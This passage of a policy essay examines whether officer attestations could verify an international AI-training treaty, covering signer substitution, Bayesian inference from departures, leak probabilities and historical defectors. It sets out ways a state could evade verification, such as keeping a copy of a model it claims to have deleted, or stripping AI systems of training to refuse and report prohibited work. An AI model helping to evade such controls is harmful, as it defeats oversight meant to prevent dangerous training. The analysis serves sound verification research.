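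The federal government has put more direct pressure on AI developers. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow its Claude models to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. An American company can therefore risk serious commercial harm by refusing its government, though Anthropic could at least refuse in public.

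### Courts, legislatures and the press

Anthropic could also sue. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while that case continued. Even a partial victory like this gives a company less reason to give in, because it can expect some help from a court. A Chinese company could not realistically defy the party in court over a matter that officials call national security.

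Courts are less helpful when they work in secret. Yahoo challenged a US surveillance order in 2007 and lost, after the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. The public learned about the threat only in 2014, when the court released documents from the case. The same could happen to an AI developer that challenged a classified training order, and its compliance officer might not be allowed to read the judgment.

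Congress can learn about some secret work without the company's help. Agencies that issue directives under the securities exception must send the congressional intelligence committees a summary every year. A legislator who objected to a treaty violation could ask questions or block funding, but might not be free to tell a foreign authority. The summary would also come too late if a 13-week run started just after the previous summary.

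The press can also be slow. Reuters reported on Yahoo's email search more than a year after the security team found the program. But its reporters found former employees who would talk, and those employees had good reason to expect that a news outlet would publish the story. A Chinese engineer with a similar story would have to take it to a foreign outlet, at much greater risk.

These institutions give the United States an advantage, mainly because they make exposure more likely and reduce the consequences of refusing. They don't stop the government from keeping a particular officer ignorant.

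### Whether the people behind the order could sign

A supporter of personal attestations could argue that these structures weaken the state's position. In the imaginary company, the party secretary, the heads of computing and personnel, 20 engineers and the ministry official all know about the run. A treaty could require the party secretary to sign alongside the compliance officer, and he couldn't claim ignorance because he delivered the order himself.

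Having the party secretary sign instead of another officer would be a real improvement in a Chinese state enterprise. The law openly gives the party the leading role there, and the secretary is easy to identify because he is usually the chairman. He knows the truth, which the other officer may not, but he owes his post to the party and is probably willing to lie. In a private company, the party members on staff elect the secretary, so he may depend less on the state, but he may also have less to do with how the company trains its models.

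Once the treaty names the party secretary as a signer, the state can send the order through somebody else. It might use the security office or the director who represents its golden share, or it might telephone the founder. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, says that legal procedures constrain ordinary Chinese regulators but not the party. It concludes that the extent of party influence over a company can be "impossible to identify".

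A broader rule, modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley, could require a signature from anyone who directs the work, whatever their title. But US prosecutors usually look for such people after a fraud has come to light, when they can demand emails and question witnesses. A verification authority would have to identify the right person in a foreign company before the reporting date, and that person may have given instructions only in conversation, with no written record. The authority would have much the same trouble with a classified American project, where the person in charge could go to prison for disclosing their role.

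The decision may have come from outside the company. If a minister ordered the run, the authority could ask him to sign an attestation, but he already speaks for the government whose claims it is trying to check. The 20 engineers are easier to find, because the authority can look for them in staff lists and computing accounts without knowing who gave the order.

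## Whether outsiders would notice the substitution

The argument against attestations assumes that a state can put its own people in place without revealing the violation. Some ways of doing this change things that foreigners can see, but others change almost nothing visible from outside.

| Route | What outsiders might see | Ordinary reason for the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal signer | A new name on the attestation, a senior researcher leaving | Resignation, promotion, illness |
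| Straw signer | A new name with no technical record | The company has hired a professional compliance manager |
| State-run laboratory | Staff moving to a defence institute, papers that stop appearing | Permitted military work, much of it secret |
| Party or security control | A small state shareholding or a new director, and often nothing | State investment in a favoured industry |
| Covert project | Researchers dropping out of public view | Retirement, a start-up, a job abroad |

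Party control is the hardest to spot. A state shareholding usually appears in a company register, but a party secretary who telephones the head of computing leaves no public trace. Moving the work to a state-run laboratory is probably the easiest to spot, because people have to move, and a large run also requires moving chips that the treaty counts. As with the removals in Argentina and Russia, outsiders may see a change clearly but be unable to prove why it happened.

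### How much a replacement should count

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a treaty party is violating the treaty in 5% of years. It replaces its signers in 60% of those years. In compliant years signers also leave, for ordinary reasons, 15% of the time. The verification authority sees a replacement and wants to know how likely a violation now is. Bayes' rule gives

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 17%.

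Out of 2,000 years of reports from similar countries, 100 would contain a violation, and 60 of those would also contain a replacement. Of the 1,900 compliant years, 285 would contain a replacement too. A violation would therefore occur in 60 of the 345 years with a replacement, or about one in six. If the authority sees no replacement, its estimate of the chance of a violation falls from 5% to about 2.4%.

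The estimated chance of a violation, 17%, is more than three times the starting figure, but an authority that accused a government after every replacement would be wrong about five times in six. Questioning a compliant government does much less harm than falsely accusing it. If it does a tenth as much harm as questioning a guilty government does good, questioning is worthwhile once the chance of a violation passes about 9%. If a false accusation does as much harm as a correct one does good, the authority should wait to accuse until the chance passes 50%. So a replacement can justify an interview with the signer who left, or a closer look at the computing logs, but not a charge of cheating. Scher makes a similar point about lie detectors, which could prompt further investigation even if they are unreliable.

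The 15% figure suits a single signer who stays in post for about seven years. If five signers each left at that rate and their decisions were unrelated, at least one would leave in 56% of compliant years, so the authority would learn very little from a single new name. Three or more would leave in only 2.7% of compliant years. In the earlier example with five signing posts and a mostly honest staff, a violating state had an 84% chance of needing to replace at least three people. Three departures in one year would therefore raise the estimate from 5% to about 62%.

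That is too high for real AI companies, because their senior people often leave together. On the same day in September 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, its chief research officer and a vice-president for research all announced that they were leaving. No AI treaty existed, so a treaty violation could not have been the reason. Senior people may also leave together because a new chief executive brings in a new team or a rival hires a whole group.

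The authority could make a similar mistake by counting one event several times. If a researcher moves to a defence institute, her name disappears from the attestation, her old employer reports a departure, and she stops publishing. Treating these as three independent warnings, each as informative as the replacement in the first example, would raise the estimate to 77%, even though one legal change of job produced all three.

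### A state that prepares before the treaty

A state can avoid this by appointing loyal signers on the day the treaty starts. When it later decides to cheat, it doesn't need to replace anyone. Its signers leave only for ordinary reasons, 15% of the time, as in a compliant state, so the authority's estimate stays at 5% whether or not a signer is replaced. If loyal signers stay longer than ordinary ones, a replacement would be slight evidence that the state was complying.

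This is the strongest reply to the idea that substitution reveals a violator, and it is largely correct for a state that planned to cheat from the beginning. It applies less well to the government in the opening example, which joined the treaty meaning to keep it and changed its mind a year later. Unless that government had chosen loyal signers as a precaution, it would have to make any substitutions under observation. If half of all violators had prepared in advance, a replacement would raise the estimate to about 12%. Under the assumptions above, that is still enough to justify questions.

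Even if a state installed loyal signers before a treaty, the change could be noticed, because the people who ran the leading AI laboratories beforehand are mostly known by name. An authority could compare the first signers with the people who held the same posts two or three years earlier. But many changes would be innocent, since companies would be reorganising anyway to prepare for a ban on much of their work. A cautious government might also want reliable people in these posts without planning to cheat. The comparison could identify signers to watch, but it would be poor evidence of what their government intended.

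Using loyal signers also doesn't hide evidence outside the attestations. If the state later moves 20 researchers to a secret project, they still have to leave their current jobs, and outsiders could notice their absence.

### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The best-known case of someone inferring a secret project from missing publications is that of the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. The *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, printed a short report of the discovery, but no American responded. By 1942 Flyorov was an air force lieutenant. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across recent foreign journals, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, and concluded that Western scientists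 were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research.

He was right about the weapons, but the papers had stopped before anyone decided to build any. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces the silence to the physicists themselves. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade laboratories in several countries to hold back their results on fission, but failed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris decided to publish. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. Within a few weeks, and without any government involvement, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject.

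In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian of the Soviet bomb says that in October 1941 President Roosevelt told his advisers to go ahead and explore a bomb. Anyone who inferred a full weapons programme from the missing papers in late 1940 would have been wrong, or at least a year early. Holloway says Moscow received much better evidence that same October, when a Soviet agent in London passed on the British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on the report. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap, and the German army was approaching Moscow. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after receiving other intelligence about German work. Flyorov's letter may have had little to do with that decision, since the same museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw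 the letter.

By 1942, missing papers also had an innocent explanation, because American scientists in many fields were publishing less. TIME reported that year that physicists read only 50 papers at a meeting in Baltimore where they usually read 150 or more, that chemists had left out reports on explosives, plastics and rubber, and that scientific bodies had openly announced "voluntary censorship" of research publications. Flyorov's inference was better than a count of papers because he knew the field well enough to know which experiments came next, and that nobody could have lost interest in them.

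Secrecy did protect what the Americans had learned. Weart describes how Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, reluctantly held back his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly and gave up on carbon. The papers describing the discovery of plutonium did not appear until April 1946, according to APS News (2024). Flyorov could infer from the silence that a project probably existed, but not how to copy it. A verification authority usually needs to know only that a project probably exists.

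#### Why silence tells less about AI

Physicists had been publishing so many papers that Flyorov could notice when they stopped. Leading AI companies already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, did not give the model's size or the computing power used to train it. If a company never publishes anything about its training methods, another year of silence is equally likely whether or not it is violating a treaty. Silence from a developer like DeepSeek, which has published detailed accounts of its methods, would be somewhat more informative.

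The treaty would weaken this sign further. If it banned frontier research, honest researchers would stop publishing that research because they had stopped doing it. Scher also proposes that the authority review permitted but sensitive work before publication, which could delay papers or keep them out of print. We should therefore expect no papers on frontier training from a state that is complying.

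Tracking individual authors would be more useful than tracking subjects. A researcher who can no longer work on frontier models will probably publish on something else, such as medical software, or turn up at a new company. If she stops publishing and leaves her employer, outsiders at least have a reason to ask what she is doing. The IAEA already collects scientific literature systematically for its safeguards work. Scher thinks the practice would adapt easily to AI, but expects it to work mainly against people who break the rules openly, for example because they object to them. A secret project would tell its staff not to publish.

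### Restrictions on researchers' travel

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

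If a treaty were in force, foreign intelligence agencies might take such restrictions as a sign of secret work. A government running a covert project would want to keep its researchers at home, where they couldn't defect or talk to foreign colleagues. But all three reports have ordinary explanations. Officials reportedly worried that travellers would reveal commercial secrets, or that the United States would detain them and use them as bargaining chips. DeepSeek had obvious reasons to stop rivals from hiring its staff. The Manus founders were in the middle of a disputed takeover.

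There was no treaty when these restrictions were imposed, so none of them could have been hiding a violation. They are mainly useful for measuring how often such restrictions appear when nothing is wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that China restricts AI researchers' travel in 90% of years when it is cheating and 80% of years when it isn't. A restriction would then raise an estimated 5% chance of cheating only to about 5.6%. A sudden extension to people who had always travelled freely, such as the engineers who run one particular computing cluster, would deserve more attention, but it could still have an innocent cause, such as a security scare or a spy case. The United States also makes people with security clearances report their foreign travel.

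### Checking who the state presents

The authority can ask to meet the people who do the relevant work and check that it has met the right ones, rather than rely on changes it happens to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest two such checks besides the test of expected knowledge mentioned earlier. Inspectors can look up a person's publications and other public traces, such as social media. They can also compare the number of people the organisation presents with the number such work normally needs.

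Suppose a laboratory presents 12 people as the whole team that runs its computing cluster, while similar laboratories employ about 40. The laboratory may be unusually efficient, or it may be hiding about 28 people. An inspector could ask the 12 who repairs the machines at night and who approved the last large job, then compare their answers with the logs. Actors would probably struggle, but 12 real engineers from a larger team may answer every technical question correctly, leaving the low headcount as the only sign that others are missing.

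Each check has a gap. Many good engineers at AI companies have never published anything, and a state can invent a modest online history. Normal staff numbers will also change as AI systems take over more of the work. These checks should be fairly good at catching an impostor, but not at catching an able loyalist who really is head of research.

The checks may be more useful for finding people whom the state has left out. The authority could take the names on a laboratory's pre-treaty papers and ask where each person works now. If the ministry has borrowed 20 of them, it must produce them or explain where they are, and inspectors can check some of the explanations. A researcher who has supposedly moved to Canada, for example, should have an employer there. In small fields, other researchers could help by noticing who is missing. One hardware security researcher told Baker and colleagues that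 only a handful of groups in the United States are very good at attacking the security of chips, and that they know each other. A state might need such people to defeat the treaty's monitoring devices, and others in the field would probably notice if they stopped attending the usual workshops.

An authority could plausibly track by name the tens of thousands of people Scher considers relevant, but not the tens of millions Scher reaches by counting every software engineer and AI chip company employee. If it tracked 20,000 researchers and 1% of them dropped out of public view each year for innocent reasons, it would have 200 absences to investigate. A covert project that recruited 20 people would add 20 more, so only one absence in 11 would lead to the project. But 20 people leaving the same laboratory within a few weeks would stand out much more than 20 scattered across the list.

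Scher also expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. If a ministry needed only three researchers and a copy of a capable model, outsiders would have very few missing researchers to notice.

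## People who know but do not sign

A ministry that has found five loyal signers still has to worry about everyone else who knows about the banned training run, such as the people who reserved the chips, prepared the training data or restarted a failed machine at night. The last premise of the argument against attestations does not cover these people because they did not sign, but any of them could reveal that the attestation is false.

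An ordinary signer therefore has more to fear as more people learn about the run. Even if every signer is a loyalist, the ministry cannot keep the run secret once an insider talks.

Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, lists four conditions that must hold before citizens can police an arms treaty by reporting their own government. Enough people must be willing to report, and they need a secure way to do it. They must be able to recognise a violation, and the authority receiving their reports must be able to tell true ones from false ones. Portnoy thought willingness would be the hardest condition to meet.

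### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for an AI agreement and hope that each could eventually verify compliance on its own. Three layers monitor chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which all rely on large groups finding it hard to keep a secret.

Under a whistleblower programme, a developer would confidentially show its employees some of what it had told the verification authority. An engineer who knows that 2,500 chips spent three months on a banned run could then discover that her employer had declared them idle. Employees would see attestations too, because an insider can contradict a false one only if she knows what it says. Inspectors would also meet employees in person at regular intervals, so a government couldn't silence them just by monitoring telephone lines.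 Baker and colleagues also suggest anonymous reports and financial rewards.

Melman (1958) called this idea "inspection by the people" in *Inspection for Disarmament*, a Columbia University study of how to police a ban on major weapons. Citizens would have a legal duty to report violations, and the inspectors would protect anyone who did. To check that reports could get through, the inspectors would keep posting letters to their own office from all over the country. A missing letter would be a warning that the government was interfering with the mail. An AI authority could test an online channel in the same way, although the test would not detect a government that reads every message and still delivers them all.

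Portnoy doubted that an authority could deliver a reward to an informant or protect her right to leave if her government was hostile. He also expected most people to do nothing when a treaty conflicted with their own government's instructions, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. AI researchers who believed a rival country was already cheating could easily conclude that a violation was justified.

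Some reports will also be false, because informants make mistakes and a cheating state could deliberately send in bad reports. Portnoy took some comfort from the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government to comment. He suggested that an arms control authority pass its reports to a rival power, which could compare them with satellite pictures and its own intelligence. This would filter out many mistakes, but an informant might hesitate knowing that a foreign intelligence service would read her report.

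Interviews can draw information from people who never meant to reveal any. Two engineers who have rehearsed the same story may still disagree about who was on duty on a particular night. But interviewers can mistake fear for guilt. In early 2003, UN inspectors asked to interview Iraqi scientists in private, and many refused unless they could bring a witness or a tape recorder, presumably to prove to their own government what they had said. American officials treated the lack of cooperation as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but the American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles. Baker and colleagues note that a reliable lie detector would make interviews much more useful, but they don't recommend trying to build one because governments could abuse it so easily.

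Intelligence work is the only one of these layers that doesn't need the suspected state's cooperation. It also has the best record. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. A country without a strong intelligence service would have to trust the United States and China to watch each other.

The staff-based layers also support chip monitoring, because a state needs accomplices to defeat the monitors. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing design, since it requires several approvals and the company tests the results for anomalies. A state may therefore have to tell more people about a run in order to hide it better from the chip monitors.

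### The chance that somebody talks

Baker and colleagues counted the people three developers publicly listed as contributors to well-known models from 2023 and 2024. The figures may not reflect current projects. The last column adds an estimate of how likely a leak would have been if everyone listed had known about a violation.

| Model | Core contributors | All listed contributors | Chance of a leak within a year |
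|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 76% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 93% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 99.8% |

The estimate comes from a simple formula. Let n be the number of insiders and let p now stand for the chance that any one of them reveals the violation in a given year. If they all decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

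The table uses a p of 0.5%, meaning that about one insider in 200 talks each year. This figure is invented, and small changes in it greatly affect the chance of a leak. At that rate, a team of 30 would have only a 14% chance of a leak in a year.

The contributor counts are rough too. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who helped design the computing system. The lists probably also omit most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. But many of the people listed worked on safety tests, products or publication, which a secret project could do without.

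The chance of a leak depends as much on how long people know about a training run as on how many of them know. If 30 people know about a run that lasts 13 weeks, the chance of a leak before it finishes is about 4%. They still know about it afterwards, so the chance rises to 78% over ten years. A leak after ten years could still put the signers in prison, but it would not help a rival that needed to stop the run.

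### Screening and shared loyalty

The formula treats all insiders as equally likely to talk. Suppose instead that 29 of the 287 each have a 5% chance of talking each year and the others would never talk. The average is still about 0.5%, and the chance of a leak is still about 77%. Suppose a security office then finds 26 of the 29 before the project starts and replaces them with people who would never talk. The chance of a leak falls to 14%, about the same as if the ministry had cut the whole team to 30.

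The security office missed one risky person in ten and still removed most of the danger. If it screens people early enough, those it rejects never learn about the run and cannot reveal it. Screening is harder when people are already on the project, because anyone the office removes then already knows the secret and may well be angry.

The formula also assumes that insiders decide independently. But members of a team read the same news, hear the same speeches and may all believe that the country is in danger. Suppose that in half of all violations the government convinces the whole staff that national survival depends on the run, and nobody talks. In the other half, each insider has a 1% chance of talking every year. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of a leak among 287 people falls from 76% to 47%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many insiders there are.

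Decisions can also influence each other in a way that helps the treaty. An engineer who learns that two colleagues share her doubts may become braver, and the three can combine what they know. A security office will try to prevent such conversations, but it can't prevent all of them in a team that has to work together every day.

Some members of the team may not know enough to count as insiders. Melman pointed out that ordinary factories often don't tell workers what their parts are for, and that the wartime atom bomb project did the same on a huge scale. An electrician at a data centre has no reason to know what the chips are computing. The people who operate a 13-week training run would be much harder to fool, so withholding information can shrink the group of insiders but probably can't reduce it to the person who gave the order.

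### Melman's evasion teams

Melman wanted an inspection system that could prevent a country from secretly building 200 to 400 large missiles, enough by his estimate to devastate a large country. Each missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, and he calculated that building them all would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. With so many people involved, he argued, a single defector would be enough to reveal the project.

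To test the system, he set up three "evasion teams" and asked each for a strategic plan to get round it. The teams worked independently and had different mixes of occupations, but included no military officers or government officials. Team A concentrated on secret production, Team B on preparations before the inspectors arrived, and Team C on evasion by a second-rank power.

All three concluded that complicated weapons would be very difficult to produce in secret, even with ingenious methods. Team B thought a government would do better to hide weapons while the treaty was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. A hidden stockpile doesn't need a factory workforce. Team B proposed placing missiles in fixed underwater positions, and it described some weapons systems that as few as six people could operate.

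Melman drew on two historical cases, Germany after the First World War and the Jewish underground in British-ruled Palestine, to describe how a secret arms producer finds and keeps its staff. The producer needs a core of people who believe in the cause enough to take serious personal risks. A government, or something like one, has to protect them, with the support of a large part of the population. They also have to learn what inspectors regard as normal. One group made small arms inside a leather tannery that smelled so bad the inspecting officers never wanted to go in.

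The teams' work led Melman to put much of his trust in public attitudes. He thought that successful evasion required an "evasion mentality", in which able people believe they ought to break the treaty and see the weapons as natural or even admirable. The best defence, in his view, was a society that found both the evasion and the weapons unthinkable. He may have been right, but a treaty can't require a society to feel that way, and a government that wants to cheat can also try to shape its citizens' opinions.

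His arithmetic is also much less reassuring for AI. Even if all of GPT-4's 287 listed contributors had worked full time for a year, their work would have been less than 1% of his lowest estimate for the missile force. Team B's plan could be adapted to AI fairly easily. A state could train a powerful model legally before the treaty began, tell the authority that it had deleted the model, and keep a copy. Only the few people who made and stored the copy would need to know.

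#### What people said they would do

Melman's study included a poll in six countries, run by the sociologist William Evan. It asked people whether they would report someone in their country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. In the United States 80% said they would, in Japan 83%, and in Britain only 50%. Among scientists and engineers 84% said they would, compared with 69% of other people, but the six samples contained just 51 scientists and engineers.

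These figures suggest that a p of 0.5% is far too low, but the question was about "someone", and many respondents may have imagined a criminal or a foreign agent. The pollsters didn't ask whether respondents would report a project that their own government had ordered and that employed them. No one polled the Soviet Union, where Melman expected little help from the public.

People in Palestine behaved very differently from Evan's respondents. For about twenty years the Jewish underground ran a network of secret workshops, some with more than a hundred workers. The British could search houses under curfew and inspect roads and ports, yet by Melman's account they found no more than 1% of the illegal arms. Former organisers told him they knew of no proven British agent among them. Pride in their security may have biased their accounts, and they would not have known about an agent they never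 caught. Still, at a p of 0.5%, a workshop of 100 people would have had a 39% chance of a leak every year, and the British should have found far more than they did.

In Germany part of the public opposed secret rearmament, but an insider who exposed it ran a serious risk. The weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an accurate article revealing work on an air force that the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. A court treated the article as treason and in 1931 sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, the responsible editor, to 18 months in prison.

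### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975 and banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons. By then the Soviets had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes and factories developed plague, anthrax and other diseases as weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed more than 30,000 people, according to Ken Alibek, one of its leaders.

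Western governments had suspicions. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign intelligence agencies had no senior insider's account of Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik contacted the British during a business trip to France.

Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, and the authorities trusted him enough to let him travel. He later said that the work had come to horrify him and that he wanted the West to know about it. More than 14 years after the convention came into force, he told the British that the programme was far larger than they had thought.

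Alibek, an army doctor who had reached the rank of colonel, was even more senior. He became Biopreparat's first deputy director in 1988. In January 1991, when British and American experts visited some of the institutes because of what Pasechnik had told them, Alibek helped to conceal the institutes' purpose. That December he visited American sites as part of a Soviet delegation. His superiors had always justified their programme by pointing to a secret American one, but he could find no sign of it. He resigned soon afterwards and left for the United States with his family in October 1992.

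This is the explanation Alibek gives in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), and it is the most flattering to him. He was also a Kazakh whose country had just become independent, and his future in Moscow was doubtful. Other specialists have disputed some of his later claims about Soviet weapons. By the time he reached the United States, President Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed, so Alibek was adding detail about a violation that foreign governments already knew about.

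If the Soviet Union had required Alibek to sign an attestation in early 1991, he would very probably have signed it, because he was deceiving foreign experts in person at the time. Less than two years later he was telling the Americans everything he knew. A state that tests its signers' loyalty by their willingness to lie can therefore still choose someone who later reveals the truth.

Biopreparat also suggests that a p of 0.5% is much too high for a closed state. Suppose that only 1,000 of its staff understood its purpose. Between March 1975 and Pasechnik's departure, they would have spent about 14,000 person-years keeping the secret, with only one known defector of his importance. At that rate, about 0.007% a year, the chance that at least one of 287 insiders would leak in a given year is about 2%. The true rate may have been higher, because junior staff may have told foreign agencies things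 that never became public. But few Soviet scientists could travel, and a government could begin to reproduce those conditions by collecting its researchers' passports.

### Hussein Kamel

Few people had closer ties to Saddam Hussein than General Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law, who had run the organisation responsible for Iraq's most secret weapons programmes. In August 1995 Kamel and his brother drove to Jordan with their wives, both daughters of Saddam, and their children.

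Kamel left because of a power struggle within Saddam's family, above all with Saddam's son Uday, and he hoped to replace Saddam. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare all its prohibited weapons to the United Nations. By the time Kamel left, Iraq had been giving UN inspectors false and incomplete declarations for more than four years, and he had helped to organise the deception.

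Iraq's government reacted quickly because it didn't know what he would tell the inspectors. It blamed him for the concealment and led the inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents. It also admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and that in 1990 it had started a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon.

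Kamel's contribution to this is still disputed. US Vice-President Dick Cheney cited the case in August 2002 to argue that defections had often revealed more than inspections. But the inspectors had already traced large imports of material for growing bacteria. On 1 July 1995, five weeks before Kamel left, Iraq had also admitted producing biological agents, though it still denied putting them into weapons. Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its prohibited weapons after the war. Cheney didn't mention this, and the searches after 2003 suggested that Kamel was largely right.

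The inspectors probably deserve the credit for discovering the biological programme, and Kamel's flight probably sped up the rest. Much of the new information came from the government he had left. An insider can therefore be valuable even if he says little that is new, as long as the state can't be sure what he has said. The state must also know that he has gone, so an anonymous whistleblower would not have had the same effect.

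Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days. Anyone in a similar position could conclude that such a promise would not protect them.

### Chang Hsien-yi

Taiwan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but its military kept working towards a bomb. The United States learned enough to object, and in 1976 Taiwan promised not to separate plutonium from reactor fuel. Some of the work took place at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel and nuclear engineer, was its deputy head in the 1980s.

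The CIA had recruited Chang in the early 1980s. In January 1988, almost 18 years after Taiwan ratified the treaty, it helped him and his family leave for the United States. American officials used what he had provided to make Taiwan shut down its large research reactor and end the programme. In interviews decades later, Chang said he had feared that ambitious politicians might use the weapons and start a war with China. He denied betraying Taiwan, where many people still consider him a traitor.

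The length of the concealment is harder to state here than for the Soviet Union, because the United States suspected Taiwan almost from the start. Chang's reports gave it the detail it needed to act on those suspicions. He began reporting years before he left, while the institute kept him in one of its most senior posts. If Taiwan had wanted a loyal signer for a false attestation, Chang would have looked like an excellent choice.

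### What the defectors can show

Pasechnik, Alibek, Kamel and Chang all held positions that their governments gave only to people they trusted. Their reasons for leaving included conscience, disillusion, ambition and fear of war. No treaty required them to sign a statement about it, so their cases can't show whether such a duty would have made them act sooner. The cases do show that insiders can expose a violation without such a duty.

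These cases also suggest that a state can't rely on loyalty to last. Alibek changed his mind after a trip abroad, and Kamel after a family quarrel. A thorough security screening in 1985 might have found nothing wrong with either man.

These delays are a problem for an AI treaty, because a large training run might take only 13 weeks. The Soviet Union had more than 14 years before its first senior defector, and Iraq had four years even with inspectors in the country. Chang's case is more encouraging, because an informant who stays in place can warn a foreign government while the work is still going on.

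Family mattered too. Alibek, Kamel and Chang all got their wives and children out. A state that let its researchers travel but kept their families at home might have stopped all three. To address this problem, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1961 that there be offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum.

Four famous defectors are a very poor sample. They are famous because they exposed something. The comparison leaves out programmes that nobody has exposed, and nobody knows how many of those there have been. The arms workshops in Palestine became public knowledge because the people who ran them won and were happy to talk about it. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before President de Klerk told parliament about them in 1993. If the government had stayed silent, outsiders might still be arguing about what it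 had built.

The sample is also biased in the other direction. Intelligence agencies protect their informants, and Chang might have remained unknown if he had not had to leave. Some leaks have probably stopped a programme or changed a negotiation without any historian hearing of them. So the public record can't provide a reliable value for p, but it does rule out the extremes, since some carefully chosen insiders do talk and some large groups keep a secret for many years.

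Portnoy thought that whether a violation could stay secret would depend on its size. If two countries were each allowed more than a thousand missiles, neither could add enough to upset the balance without thousands of people noticing. If all nuclear weapons were illegal, a few scientists and politicians could put together three or four bombs small enough to fit in suitcases. Training a large model currently falls somewhere between these two cases, and AI may be moving it closer to the second.

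### Fewer people, more machines

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If AI systems can do engineers' work, a ministry needs fewer engineers, which leaves fewer people who might talk.

The figure has limits. It covers one company, which measured itself and used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work that Claude led, so somebody at Anthropic knew what it was for. The figure is also a share of the work, and the company could respond to faster research by doing more research with the same staff.

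If the number of insiders did fall by 26%, though, a team of 287 would become 212, and at a p of 0.5% the chance of a leak within a year would drop from 76% to 65%. That would hardly change a government's plans and might do little damage to a treaty. If automation removed 90% of the team, 29 people would be left and the chance would be about 14%. A reduction that large may come soon if the share that AI systems lead keeps growing at anything like the rate Anthropic reported.

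Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI systems can do all the engineering. Someone has to lead the organisation, build and repair the data centres, and monitor the systems. The leaders would know about a violation, but many of the builders and repair staff wouldn't. A smaller team is also easier to screen, so p would probably fall along with n.

The people left would mostly be senior, as the four defectors were. That is a little encouraging, because senior insiders know the whole project and foreign governments take them seriously. But the four cases do not show that senior people are more likely to talk, because junior defectors who knew only one part of a programme are much less likely to become famous.

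Baker and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might replace the lost insiders. A treaty could require developers to train the AI systems that do their engineering to refuse prohibited work and try to report it. A state could remove or omit that training, but it would need people to do so, and they would know why it had asked. Those people might already be running the project, however, in which case the state would add no insiders.

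## Rules that would make substitution harder

Insiders who might talk make a false signature riskier, and the treaty's drafters could add rules about the signers themselves. For example, they could bar the state from choosing the signers, or station someone the state doesn't employ in the building where the signers work. A determined state can get around every such rule, though some are much harder to get around than others.

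### Signers who control the chips

The simplest rule is to require signatures from the holders of named posts, limited to jobs that nobody could do properly without knowing about a large training run. Someone has to design the run and reserve the chips, so the treaty might name the head of training and the head of computing. In the imaginary company with a party committee, the compliance officer signed in good faith while the head of computing booked 2,500 chips to "a government customer". Under this rule, the head of computing would also have had to sign, knowing that the statement was false.

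Naming these posts restores the knowledge condition and excludes most straw signers. To exclude the rest, the rule must require signers to do the work of the post as well as hold its title.

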